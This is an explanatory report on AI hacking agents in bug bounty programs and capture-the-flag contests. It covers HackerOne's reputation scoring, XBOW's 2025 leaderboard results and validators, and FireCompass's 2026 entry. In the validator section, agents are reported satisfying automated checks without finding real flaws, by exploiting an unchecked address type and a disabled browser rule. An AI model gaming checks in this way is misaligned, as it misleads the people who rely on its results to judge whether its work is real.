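# AI systems in live hacking competitions and public bug bounty programs

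## How bug bounties, hacking contests and security advisories keep score

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on a company's server. People who look for these flaws with permission can show their results in three main ways. They can report to a bug bounty program, in which an organization makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws in named systems. They can enter a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), in which a team proves each success by submitting a secret string called a flag. They can also be named in a security advisory, the public notice that describes a flaw and usually its fix.

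AI systems have appeared in bug bounties, hacking contests and security advisories since 2025. Most are agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser and a command line and choose each step based on the last result. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other firms, calls these systems hackbots. One of them, XBOW, led HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025, according to *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. A rank like XBOW's depends on the scoring rule, and scoring rules reward quite different things.

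### The path of a bug report

Suppose a researcher finds that changing one number in a web address opens another customer's invoice. She checks that the website is in scope, meaning that the program allows testing on it, and submits a report through HackerOne. The report starts in the state "new" and then goes through triage, where reviewers check whether it is real, not already reported and in scope. Some programs pay for a first check by HackerOne's staff, but according to HackerOne's *Report States*, the program's own team still reviews the report and can change both the outcome and the severity. At GitLab, a company that makes tools for programmers, the staff handbook page *HackerOne Process* has employees recheck HackerOne's findings, look for earlier reports of the same flaw and calculate a severity score before they mark the report "triaged".

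If the team cannot reproduce the flaw, it asks the researcher for more information. If she doesn't reply within 30 days, the report closes without penalty to her. If the team confirms the flaw, the company fixes it, may ask her to test the fix, and closes the report as "resolved".

HackerOne attaches points to these outcomes. Each account starts with a reputation of 100, which then moves with every report and cannot fall below zero. HackerOne's *Reputation* gives the values:

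| Outcome | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | The team confirmed the flaw, or has since fixed it | +7 |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the company already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Informative | The information is correct but calls for no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible security flaw | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, and may be incoherent or abusive | −10 |

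HackerOne awards the seven points at triage and takes them back if the report later closes in any state other than resolved. A count of valid reports, meaning those marked triaged or resolved, can therefore shrink slightly. Duplicates need a separate count. A duplicate earns two points if the original report proves valid and was still open when the duplicate came in, and none if the company had already fixed the flaw. HackerOne deducts five points if the original was already public or was itself not applicable. Someone with many duplicates may be finding real flaws, but too late to be useful.

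A payment brings further points, and usually more of them. HackerOne compares each bounty with the average that the same program pays. A bounty at least one standard deviation above the mean adds 50 points, any other bounty above the mean adds 25, one at or below the mean but within a standard deviation of it adds 15, and anything smaller adds 10. Take a program with a mean bounty of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $600. A payment of $1,600 there is worth 50 points and a payment of $1,500 only 25. At a thriftier program with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $100, a $300 bounty is worth the full 50. (A program's first ten bounties all count as the lowest tier until HackerOne has enough payments to calculate the spread.)

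HackerOne says that reputation is weighted by both the bounty and the severity of the flaw, but its published tables list no points for severity itself. Severity affects reputation through the bounty, since programs generally pay more for worse flaws. Vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) accept reports but pay nothing, so they offer no bounty points, and reports to HackerOne's Essential VDPs earn no reputation at all.

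### Many small reports against a few large ones

Reputation is a running total, so a researcher with many minor findings can outscore one with a few serious ones. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines two averages that correct for this. Signal is the average reputation per report, from −10 to 7, and reflects how often a researcher's reports are valid. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50, and reflects how serious the paid findings were. The invented figures below show two researchers over the same period.

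| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 4 critical, all in the top bounty tier | 20 minor, all in the lowest bounty tier |
| Reports closed as not applicable | 0 | 20 |
| Points from report outcomes | 28 | 140 − 100 = 40 |
| Points from bounties | 200 | 200 |
| Reputation gained | 228 | 240 |
| Signal | 7 | 1 |
| Impact | 50 | 10 |

B comes out ahead although half of B's reports were wrong and none of the rest was serious. On another platform the order would change. HackenProof's *Points Guide* awards fixed points by severity, from 10 for a resolved low-severity report to 100 for a critical one, so on those points alone A would lead by 400 to 200. (HackenProof then adds a separate score for bounties.)

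Signal leaves out duplicates and informative reports, so a system could send hundreds of correct but useless reports and keep a perfect Signal. Programs still use it to decide who can submit reports. After receiving over 30 reports in a month, Node.js, a widely used open-source project for running JavaScript, began to require a Signal of at least 1, which Researcher B would just meet. It makes an allowance for newcomers.

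A claim to be "first on HackerOne" also needs to specify the leaderboard. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* lists separate rankings by country, time frame, type of flaw and type of program, and one that counts only reputation from high and critical reports, on which B would score nothing. The company has since separated individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives", a change it announced in *Hacking in the Age of AI*. Later, its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since May 11, 2026, required companies to identify themselves. Under HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, a company has one account and one leaderboard entry, and visitors see only individuals unless they change the filter. Accounts are classified by who operates them, so a person who works alone with an AI agent still ranks among the individuals. HackerOne has no separate registration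 for agents.

### Capture-the-flag contests

Bug bounty researchers search real systems that may have no flaws to find. In most CTFs, the organizers plant the flaws, so they know an answer exists. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes the two usual CTF formats.

In the more common Jeopardy format, teams work through separate puzzles in roughly any order. A puzzle may be a small website with a planted flaw, a program to take apart, or a badly designed cipher. Solving it reveals the flag, which a server checks without a human judge. Teams cannot interfere with each other, and some prominent contests set no limit on team size.

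Organizers may give each puzzle a fixed value, but it is hard to guess in advance which puzzles will prove difficult. Many therefore let the value fall as more teams solve the puzzle. In CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, the documentation of a software package for running contests, the rule amounts to this:

value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

The result is rounded up and never drops below the minimum. "Decay" is the number of solves at which the value reaches that minimum. With an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 20, a puzzle is worth 475 points after five solves, 400 after ten and 100 after twenty. The new value applies to everyone, so teams that solved the puzzle early lose points as more teams solve it.

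This has the opposite effect to HackerOne's running total. Under the same settings, a team earns 2,495 points for five puzzles that no other team solves, but only 2,000 for twenty puzzles that at least twenty teams solve. An AI system can therefore rank higher or lower than the number of puzzles it solved would suggest. The rule also depends on hard puzzles staying hard for most entrants. Debono, in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, complains that organizers may spend months on a puzzle only for a model released the day before the contest to solve it on its first attempt. His employer, the security firm OtterSec, has committed $100,000 to keeping contests competitive.

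In the attack-defense format, each team runs a copy of the same flawed services, attacks the other teams' copies and repairs its own. ENOWARS, one such contest, places new flags in the services every few minutes, so a team has to keep repeating a successful attack and usually writes a script to do it. The format takes more effort to organize and is rarer in public events. Still, CTFtime, a site that lists and ranks contests, records 140 teams at the nine-hour FAUST CTF in September 2025.

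Scoring has to reward defense as well as attack. For the 2018 finals at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era* set the weights at 40% for stolen flags, 40% for services that stayed secure while other teams' were exploited, and 20% for tasks in which teams competed for the best solution to a problem. The organizers tested every repair and rejected any that broke the service, because teams could otherwise defend a program by switching it off. A good result in this format is evidence of speed and an ability to repair code, which Jeopardy puzzles hardly test.

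A few contests don't use planted flaws. In exploit contests, teams attack real software to find unknown flaws, much like a bug bounty with a deadline. In audit contests, many reviewers search one codebase of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and split a shared prize using formulas specific to those contests.

### CVE numbers, severity scores and credit

Points are recorded only on the platform or the scoreboard. The more lasting record of a flaw is its numbered entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program authorizes organizations, many of them software makers, to assign numbers for products in their field, and a researcher requests a number from whichever organization covers the product. For flaws reported through a bug bounty, HackerOne offers the request form to the organization that runs the program. The invoice flaw would probably get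 no number, because it exists on one company's website and disappears once the company repairs it. A flaw in a library that thousands of firms have installed needs one so that they all know to update. AI systems that work mainly on corporate websites may therefore have many valid reports and few CVEs, while the reverse can be true of those that read open-source code.

Severity is usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, whether the attack needs an account or a victim who clicks on something, and how badly it damages the secrecy, integrity or availability of data. An invoice flaw that let any logged-in customer read everyone's private records, but not alter them, would score 6.5 under version 3.1, which is medium. If the customer could also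 alter the records, it would score 8.1, which is high. Critical scores begin at 9. The reporter can propose a score, but the program's team or the software maker normally settles it, and the two sides may disagree. Outside databases sometimes publish a third score.

Credit is the line in an advisory or CVE record that names who or what found the flaw. The organization that publishes the notice writes the credit, generally from what the finder supplied, and CVE records have optional fields for it. HackerOne's *Top Hackers* describes a simpler, automatic form of credit, a public thanks page for everyone whose resolved report earned reputation. A credit to an AI system shows that someone thought it deserved the mention, but not how much of the work it did.

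### Who did the work

Scoreboards have the same gap because a correct flag does not show how a team obtained it, as Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*. In the student CTFs they ran, which were built around language models, they required conversation logs or complete records of the agent's actions. They gave no points for a flag without visible steps leading to it.

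The public cases can be sorted by three levels of human help. A run is *autonomous* if no person acts during it. At AI Village's *HalCTF*, a contest for agents at DEF CON in August 2026, entrants prepared an agent beforehand, and once a run began, it had to find the flags on its own. Work is *human-reviewed* if a person only checks the results before submission. HackerOne required this of XBOW in 2025. According to The Star, someone at the company that operates a hackbot must vet each finding to weed out invented ones. Work is *human-steered* if a person directs the search. In the main 2025 contest that Xi and colleagues studied, students on 17 teams wrote the prompts and ran many of the tools themselves.

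Those teams solved 2.7 of the 16 puzzles on average. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined an agent with human intervention, also a form of steering, averaged 7.7. These figures are not enough to establish which arrangement works best, because the smaller groups had only two and three teams and there was no control for prior skill. The differences do show why a result means little unless the reader knows which arrangement produced it.

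Some papers use finer scales of autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a six-level scale, from no tools to full autonomy, and places most real security systems in the middle. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. This distinction applies to hackbots too, since a company may keep a human reviewer because the platform requires one, even if the agent seldom errs. Even with an "autonomous" agent, people built it, picked its target and started the run.

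Each case raises three questions. The first is what the organizers counted, such as points, valid reports, flags or CVEs, and whether the total included duplicates and rejected reports. The second is who helped the AI system, and at what stage. The third is what the targets were, and whether the system's operators were free to pick the easiest. A flaw planted in a puzzle, one in a forgotten corporate website and one in a heavily reviewed open-source library can each count as one success.

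## XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard in 2025

XBOW is a startup whose product, also called XBOW, looks for security flaws in websites by attacking them with the owner's permission. Oege de Moor, who previously led a research group at GitHub, founded the company. The system runs on language models from other firms. Its engineers first tested it on practice puzzles, including 104 of their own that no model had seen in training. They then ran it on open-source web applications, where it could read the source code and found flaws that nobody had reported before, some of which received CVE numbers. HackerOne was a harder test because the system could examine each website only from the outside, and the programs' own teams judged its reports.

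In February 2025, HackerOne co-founder Prins quoted XBOW in *Welcome, Hackbots* as saying that it had sent 65 reports on the platform since September and reached 11th place in the US. By late June, the total was nearly 1,060 and the system ranked first in the country, according to XBOW's blog post *The Road to Top 1*.

### From a program's rules to a suspected flaw

HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a startup could afford to test, so XBOW did much of its work before any attack. Each program publishes its scope and a policy on which methods and flaws it accepts. Programs write these rules for people and in no fixed format, so XBOW used language models to extract them, and its staff did some of the work by hand. The results were imperfect, and one program removed XBOW because the program's policy did not allow automatic scanners.

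XBOW's software then expanded each permitted domain into its subdomains and scored every site to find the targets most worth the effort. The score was based on what the page looked like, whether a firewall protected it, how the server answered and redirected requests, whether there was a login form, how many parts of the site a visitor could reach, and which technologies it used. The company has not published the weights of these signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the score favored easy sites over important ones.

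Large companies also tend to run many copies of the same site, such as test versions, and a flaw in one is likely to exist in the rest. To avoid attacking them all, XBOW used SimHash, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints, to compare the text of the pages, and it compared screenshots in a similar way. It then grouped matching sites and concentrated on the distinct ones.

In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor explained that someone had to give XBOW's agent a web address and perhaps login details, after which it worked alone. A traditional scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches a list of known patterns. An agent like XBOW's can pick the parts of a site that look promising, write its own attack, read the server's response and try something else. XBOW set a time limit for each task, and its engineers took more than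 100 attempts as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

### How the validators work

XBOW then sent suspected flaws to a validator, an automated check that a flaw can be triggered. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explained why the company did not just ask a language model whether each finding was real.

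His argument starts from a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test detects 99 of the 100 people who have the disease. But it also gives a positive result for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 false alarms. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill (99 out of 10,098). Exploitable flaws are also rare among the many pages and input fields an agent examines, so even a fairly accurate judge would mostly raise false alarms.

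Letting the agent run commands and test its suspicions does not solve this. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's.

XBOW's solution was to make the agent submit evidence in a set form, which a validator written in ordinary code then checks. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the agent supplies a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that the code runs on the target's site. For a flaw that gives an attacker control over database queries, the agent supplies two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time. Unlike a scanner with fixed rules, the agent can work out how to produce such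 evidence on an unusual site.

The most reliable check comes from capture-the-flag contests. Someone plants a random string where no outsider should be able to read it, and an agent that returns the string must have gained access. On HackerOne, XBOW could not plant strings on other companies' servers, so it relied on the checks in the lower two rows of this table, which follows Dolan-Gavitt's classification.

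| Check | What it requires | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Secret string in the server's files, its database or an internal web server | Control of the target | Large-scale tests of open-source software |
| Secret string in a private profile or an administrator's page | Manual work on each application | Close study of one application |
| Direct test of cross-site scripting, of redirects to outside sites, or of corrupted stored copies of a page | Nothing from the owner | Bug bounties |
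| Indirect signs of file reading, command execution, database access or requests to internal servers | Nothing from the owner | Bug bounties, with somewhat more false alarms |

Several of the most damaging types of flaw are in the last row, where the evidence is weakest. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 10% depending on the type of flaw, so for some types it was above the "zero" in the title of his colleague's talk.

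A stricter validator rejects more real flaws. If the agent claims that it can read any file on a server, the validator could accept a copy of one standard system file, which would let through more false alarms. It could instead demand a working program that fetches whichever file the validator names, and then it would miss some real flaws. (XBOW's June post also mentions validators that used a language model, so not every check was as mechanical as those in the talk.)

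The agents also found ways to satisfy a validator without finding a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt remarked that cheating is easier than finding a new flaw. In one case the engineers had forgotten to check what kind of address the agent submitted, and the agent supplied one that ran code in the browser without loading the target's site. In another they had switched off one of the browser's security rules, which let the agent rewrite the browser's history.

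Even when a result is genuine, code can confirm only that something happened, not that the owner objects to it. Many home file servers, for example, deliberately let their users read every file. Similarly, to confirm the invoice flaw described earlier, a validator would have to know who is allowed to see which invoice. Dolan-Gavitt said that this type of flaw and errors in business logic are inherently hard to validate automatically. Because of its validators' limits, XBOW could report in bulk only flaws with a clear mechanical effect.

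### The staff review

XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne required. Prins had announced the rule in February 2025, when he wrote that hackbots must not yet be fully autonomous. Operators are also responsible for what their hackbots do, and they receive the bounties.

XBOW's June post nevertheless describes the system as "fully autonomous" and in need of no human input. De Moor gives a more exact account, in which people guided the system at the start and checked its results at the end. By the company's description, the search itself was autonomous, but people helped prepare the list of targets and reviewed the reports before they reached HackerOne.

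*Cybersecurity AI* goes further and argues that a person with a veto is part of the system, even if the review happens hours later. It argues that the validators don't count towards autonomy either, because they are scripted tests that can't settle a novel case. The paper's author develops a competing system, CAI, which he also describes as semi-autonomous. His objection is sound for the leaderboard, which ranked only reports that XBOW's staff had approved. It is weaker against the claim that the agent found the flaws by itself.

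The more findings the staff rejected, the more the HackerOne results owe to their review rather than to the agent. A reader asked about the rejection rate in a discussion of the June post on the forum Hacker News, according to the copy of the thread at frontpage, but XBOW did not include a figure in its posts from that summer.

### What the programs decided

XBOW did publish what happened after submission, as of late June 2025.

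| Status | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12% |
| Total | 1,044 | |

The categories add up to 1,044, slightly short of the "nearly 1,060" in the same post, and XBOW does not explain the gap. Programs had so far accepted 433 reports as valid (resolved or triaged), or 41% of the total. In that percentage, reports still in the queue count the same as rejected ones.

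A fairer measure of accuracy leaves out the 158 new and pending reports. Of the 886 that programs had decided, 49% were valid, which roughly reflects how often XBOW told a program something new and relevant. Many of the others were duplicates, which usually describe a real flaw. Counting duplicates as real raises the rate to 72%, which better reflects how often XBOW found real flaws.

Even 72% may understate how often the agent was technically right. Informative reports also contain correct information, and XBOW says many of its informative reports came from programs that exclude certain flaws, such as those in another company's product. On the most generous reading, in which all 209 informative reports described real flaws, the rate would be 96%. But programs still have to read reports that their policies exclude. XBOW's process began with reading those policies, so some of these reports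 probably resulted from errors at that step.

XBOW's own team closed most of the 36 reports marked "not applicable," which means those reports had passed the validator and the staff check before the company withdrew them.

Only 130 reports, 15% of those decided, had led to a confirmed fix. Another 303 were triaged, and XBOW says most of these went to VDPs that acknowledged the flaw but did not resolve it. If "most" means more than half, VDPs account for at least 152 of the 433 valid reports, or over a third. XBOW also says that around 45% of its findings were awaiting resolution, which it takes as a sign of their volume and impact. That share matches the triaged, new and pending reports combined (461 of 1,044), so it includes reports that no program had yet confirmed.

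These figures contradict the same post's statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real and actionable issue. At that point, program owners had not ruled on 158 submissions, and another 245 had been closed as informative or not applicable. The post also mentions "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", although XBOW had submitted only about a thousand. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had validated every bug it reported, and Dolan-Gavitt wrote on Hacker News that every report came with executable proof. These more modest claims can both be true given the table, because they describe XBOW's own checks, not the programs' verdicts. *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, a notice from NYU, where Dolan-Gavitt is a professor, gives a total of 285 vulnerabilities for the system, which matches no line in the table.

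XBOW's share of valid reports also varied widely between programs. A reader on Hacker News counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney (92%), but 3 out of 43 at AT&T (7%). Other readers in the thread suggested that this was because Disney pays no bounties and opens far more websites to testing, while AT&T pays up to $5,000 and excludes more. Two programs are too few to tell which of these differences matters most, but the gap suggests that XBOW's overall rate of 49% depends heavily on which programs it chose.

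### First in the US, then first "globally"

In June 2025, XBOW announced that it had reached first place on a HackerOne leaderboard. Prins confirmed in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that it had topped the US leaderboard "measured by reputation". The ranking covered one quarter, April to June. A Hacker News reader found nothing on XBOW's profile to support the claim, and another pointed to the leaderboard for that quarter with the country set to the United States. TechSpot reported that XBOW's reputation was nearly 25% higher than that of the closest human, but wrote that XBOW had topped "the HackerOne leaderboard" without mentioning that the ranking was for the US.

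Volume explains much of XBOW's rank. At seven points each, 433 valid reports would bring about 3,000 points before any points for bounties, less those for reports to VDPs that award no reputation. Most of this work fell within the quarter, since programs had assigned a severity, usually medium, to 885 of XBOW's findings in the 90 days before the post. One disadvantage for XBOW was that it had no backlog of older reports waiting for triage, while established researchers could collect points that quarter for earlier work.

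XBOW's average score was less remarkable. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW scored around 17, apparently on Impact, which has a maximum of 50. An ordinary bounty earns 15 points, so 17 suggests that most of XBOW's payments were ordinary bounties. Prins said that such tools excel in volume but not yet in business impact. De Moor disputed the view that his system found only simple flaws and promised to publish harder examples.

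Rankings also depend on competition. A commenter on Hacker News, who said he had co-founded a company in the field, pointed out that nobody can make a living from programs that pay nothing, so many easy flaws remain there. XBOW had investors and wanted test results more than bounties, and de Moor acknowledged that the system cost more to run than it earned. XBOW could therefore afford to search programs that a self-employed researcher could not. Doing so helps a participant climb a leaderboard based on reputation, but the ranking doesn't show who is better at finding difficult flaws.

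Waisman (2025), XBOW's head of security, made a larger claim in August. He wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that just before Black Hat, held early that month, the system had "reached #1 globally in Q2". The ranking again covered April to June, but this time it was worldwide. He does not explain how XBOW's position changed after the quarter ended, though programs may have been late in judging some of its reports.

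Waisman does not say whether XBOW ranked first worldwide on HackerOne's old combined leaderboard or on its new one for companies. HackerOne announced the split on August 5, to start that same week. First place on the combined board would mean that XBOW had outscored every human researcher on the platform that quarter, rather than only other companies. The combined board seems more likely, because Waisman offers the rank as proof that an autonomous hacker can match a human one, and a companies-only ranking would not prove that. But HackerOne had confirmed only the US rank, and its announcement of the split mentions no global one, so the claim of first place worldwide rests on XBOW's word.

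### After the leaderboard

In the same post, Waisman announced that XBOW would stop pursuing leaderboard rank. The company had joined HackerOne to find out whether an autonomous system could match human hackers, and he considered the question answered. XBOW would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release, before flaws could expose anyone. It would stay on HackerOne to get feedback and try out experimental features. Waisman doesn't mention money, but XBOW spent more on computing than it earned in bounties, so it had little financial reason to continue.

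Waisman (2025), in *Black Hat & DEF CON*, reports that XBOW also ran its system on real HackerOne targets in front of conference visitors in August. The system found "dozens of vulnerabilities" and produced a working demonstration of each, according to the post. Waisman does not name the targets or say whether the programs accepted the findings, so the results cannot be compared with the June figures. Neither of his August posts updates those figures.

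A later test of XBOW's accuracy used open-source software rather than a live target. *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido*, a 2026 article by Pedhapati from a company that sells a competing product, quotes a comparison that the security firm Doyensec carried out and Aikido, another competitor, sponsored. XBOW took about a week to test Fider, an open-source web application, and reported 25 flaws, of which Doyensec judged 24 (96%) to be real. The result deserves some trust because a rival paid for the test, although it covers only one application. The rate is far above the 49% on HackerOne, but findings there had to be not only real but also new, within the program's rules and important enough for the company to act on.

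## Company-run AI agents on HackerOne since XBOW

XBOW, a company with investors and a security team, took first place in June 2025 on a leaderboard it shared with people who worked alone. In his review of the hackbots' first five months, Prins wrote that the ranking was "no longer just a competition of individual minds" and that HackerOne planned to separate individuals from companies. More hackbots were also arriving, and some already earned bounties. HackerOne began ranking companies separately in August 2025.

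### What a company's rank means after the split

Prins explained the reasons in HackerOne's announcement. He said that individuals, groups and bots all find real flaws but work in fundamentally different ways, and that viewers should be able to see how a result came about. He added that hackbots did well on flaws with predictable behavior, such as cross-site scripting, while individual researchers still found most of the high-impact flaws worldwide. He gave no figures for either group.

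A company's rank now means less than XBOW's did in June 2025, when XBOW had outscored every individual and company on the US leaderboard. Companies are now ranked only against other companies, so any number of individuals may have more points than a highly ranked company. The category also includes consultancies with human testers, so the other companies need not use AI.

HackerOne's country leaderboards include only accounts that have chosen to list their country, and viewers can restrict a ranking to one type of target, such as web applications. These filters further reduce the number of competitors, so a company can rank first against very few others.

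### HackerOne's rules for companies and for AI

The *HackerOne Program Audit* (May 2026) from pwnkit, another security agent, describes new HackerOne rules for organizations that run automation on the platform. They would become "Commercial Community Members" and would have to declare which of their reports came from an agent. HackerOne's own terms support only part of this account.

Under HackerOne's terms, an account is commercial if it belongs to a company, if someone uses it on a company's behalf, or if a third party pays the user to take part. The definition does not depend on automation, so a person who works alone with AI agents still counts as an individual, even if she has set up a company to receive her bounties. Staff who work under a company's account must disclose this to programs, but the terms do not require anyone to label a report that an agent wrote.

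The terms impose other duties on companies. Each must name one to three owners with legal authority to represent it, and HackerOne verifies their identity every year. Companies may not use HackerOne's name in a press release without written permission. They may not train AI models on data from the platform, or enter non-public information from it, including login credentials, into another firm's AI tools unless HackerOne or the program allows it. A company would therefore seem to need permission if its agent runs on another firm's language model and signs in with a test account that a program supplied through HackerOne.

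pwnkit is right about the penalties, which appear in HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* and apply to individuals as well as companies. Anyone who sends large numbers of low-quality or unverified reports, with or without AI, gets a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent one. HackerOne can make the penalty harsher or milder. In late November 2026, the code also still contained the 2025 rule on human review of hackbots' findings, which applies even to programs that pay nothing.

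Individual programs can be stricter. pwnkit searched the policies of 590 programs for words such as "automated" and "scanner", and sorted them as follows.

| Policy on automation | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 131 | 22% |
| Discourages or limits it | 198 | 34% |
| Does not mention it | 259 | 44% |
| Explicitly allows it | 2 | 0.3% |

A keyword search can misread a policy, and pwnkit has not released the data for individual programs. Its conclusion that very few programs are open to AI agents also depends on how one reads silence. pwnkit argues that silence is not consent. But HackerOne's code encourages responsible use of AI to find flaws, provided that researchers respect each program's limits. If a program sets no limit on automation, a careful agent would seem to be within the rules, which raises the number of available programs from two to as many as 261. (Some of these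 were not accepting reports when pwnkit checked.)

### How FireCompass ran its agent

The best-documented company entry since XBOW is from FireCompass, which sells AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find flaws). It ran its agent on HackerOne from April to June 2026, on a stated budget of about $5,000 a month. Its blog post (FireCompass, 2026) describes the method and gives the outcome of each of the 150 reports the company sent in that period.

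The process began with targets that programs had just added to their scope, because other researchers had had the least time to search them. One group of agents mapped each target, including forgotten sites and addresses buried in its code. A second group tried attacks, and a third had to prove that suspected flaws could be exploited. Coordinating software set the order of work and could combine several findings into a longer attack.

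FireCompass used language models from several firms for difficult tasks, such as planning a multi-step attack, and its own smaller, faster and cheaper models for frequent, narrow decisions. A separate layer of fixed rules checked every action before it reached a live website. It blocked targets outside the program's scope, capped the rate of requests, and by default stopped the agent from changing or deleting data. FireCompass says that these restrictions reduced the number of reports, and that this was intentional.

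Finally, a person checked each finding before submission, so the work was human-reviewed. FireCompass does not report how many findings the reviewers rejected.

FireCompass's agent most often reported broken access control, with 48 reports by the company's count. This category includes the invoice flaw and others that are hard to validate automatically, unlike the flaws that suited XBOW's validators. In its post, FireCompass does not explain how its agents confirmed the 48 findings or say how many the programs accepted.

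### What happened to the 150 reports

The table compares FireCompass's results with XBOW's from a year earlier. The percentages leave out reports that programs had not yet decided.

| Status | FireCompass reports | FireCompass share | XBOW share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 5% | 15% |
| Triaged | 13 | 10% | 34% |
| Duplicate | 58 | 44% | 23% |
| Informative | 49 | 37% | 24% |
| Not applicable | 6 | 5% | 4% |
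| Under review | 18 | | |
| Total | 150 | | |

FireCompass' press release, *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), gives 150 reports for the main period and 204 for the whole experiment. It also mentions 18 reports still under review without specifying which total includes them. The categories in the blog post add up to 150 only with those 18, so the main-period total includes them. The blog post gives 205 reports for the whole experiment, not 204.

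Programs accepted 19 reports, which is 12.7% of the 150, or 14% of the 132 they had decided. XBOW's equivalent figure was 49%. FireCompass prefers a broader measure that includes duplicates, which raises its success rate to 51% of all reports, or 58% of those decided, compared with 72% for XBOW.

The broader measure assumes that all 58 duplicates described real flaws. Most probably did, but a duplicate can repeat a report that was not applicable. FireCompass could settle this by publishing how many of its duplicates raised or lowered its reputation.

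FireCompass blames the duplicates on slow submission. It paid for only one shift of human review a day, and it says competitors reported the same flaws minutes or hours before its own findings cleared the queue. This is plausible, especially as *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that the number of reports on HackerOne more than doubled in a year. But FireCompass's post includes no data on how long each finding waited or how far ahead the first report was. The agent may also have found mainly flaws that were easy for others to find. In that case, extra reviewers would help only with flaws that competitors reported while FireCompass's finding was waiting for review.

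Slow review cannot explain the 49 informative reports, a third of the total, which programs closed as correct but not worth acting on. FireCompass describes the agent as precise because programs marked only 4% of its reports as not applicable, but that figure excludes the informative reports.

FireCompass's severity figures include reports that programs didn't accept. Of the 101 reports with a severity rating, 14 were critical and 51 were high, or 64% together. But only 77 of the 150 reports were accepted or duplicates, so at least 24 of the rated reports were neither. A rating therefore doesn't show that a program accepted the report or agreed that the flaw was serious. FireCompass doesn't break down severity for the 19 accepted reports.

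FireCompass's agent did far better on puzzles than on HackerOne. The company later reported that the agent solved 100 of the 104 puzzles XBOW had created at the first attempt, and the other four after retries. No competitor could claim a flaw in these puzzles first, as can happen on HackerOne.

### How 19 accepted reports reached third place

FireCompass announced four peak ranks. Three come from leaderboards it captured on July 17, 2026, filtered to US businesses and web applications. The fourth, its OWASP rank, appears only in the press release, which gives no filter for it.

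| Rank | Leaderboard | Period | What the board counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | US country board | April to June | Reputation gained by accounts listed in the US |
| 1 | OWASP A01, probably broken access control | April to June | Reputation from accepted reports of that type |
| 2 | Highest Critical Reputation | July 1 to 17 | Reputation from accepted reports of high or critical severity |
| 1 | Up and Comers | July 1 to 17 | Reputation of accounts whose first valid report was at most 90 days old |

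FireCompass does not give its reputation for the quarter, but HackerOne's points table allows an estimate. Nineteen accepted reports earn 133 points. If each also received an ordinary bounty, worth another 15 points, the total would be 418, minus up to 30 for the reports marked not applicable. Duplicates could raise or lower it. At best, with a top-tier bounty for every accepted report and two points for every duplicate, the 150 reports would have earned just under 1,200 points by the end of June.

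Even 1,200 points is modest compared with XBOW's 433 valid reports up to June 2025, which were worth about 3,000 points before any bounties. If FireCompass finished third with at most 1,200 points, every US business below it gained less than that from web applications over three months. The most likely explanation is that few US companies were competing seriously. FireCompass doesn't say how many companies were on the filtered board, and third place would mean much less if there were only a few.

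FireCompass's two July ranks cover only 17 days, during which it sent 37 reports. FireCompass points out that it ranked ahead of XBOW on the board for serious flaws, but XBOW had announced almost a year earlier that it would stop pursuing leaderboard rank. In the Up and Comers category, FireCompass competed only with other newcomers.

FireCompass's descriptions of these results vary. Its blog post mentions the "world's top three", although the filter covered only US businesses. EC-Council (2026), a training company that has invested in FireCompass, more precisely refers to HackerOne's "top three U.S. business researchers". FireCompass's later report on the puzzles gives a rank of second for April to June and sixth of all time but doesn't name the leaderboard. The quarterly rank may have risen as programs judged more reports, since HackerOne recalculates its leaderboards daily.

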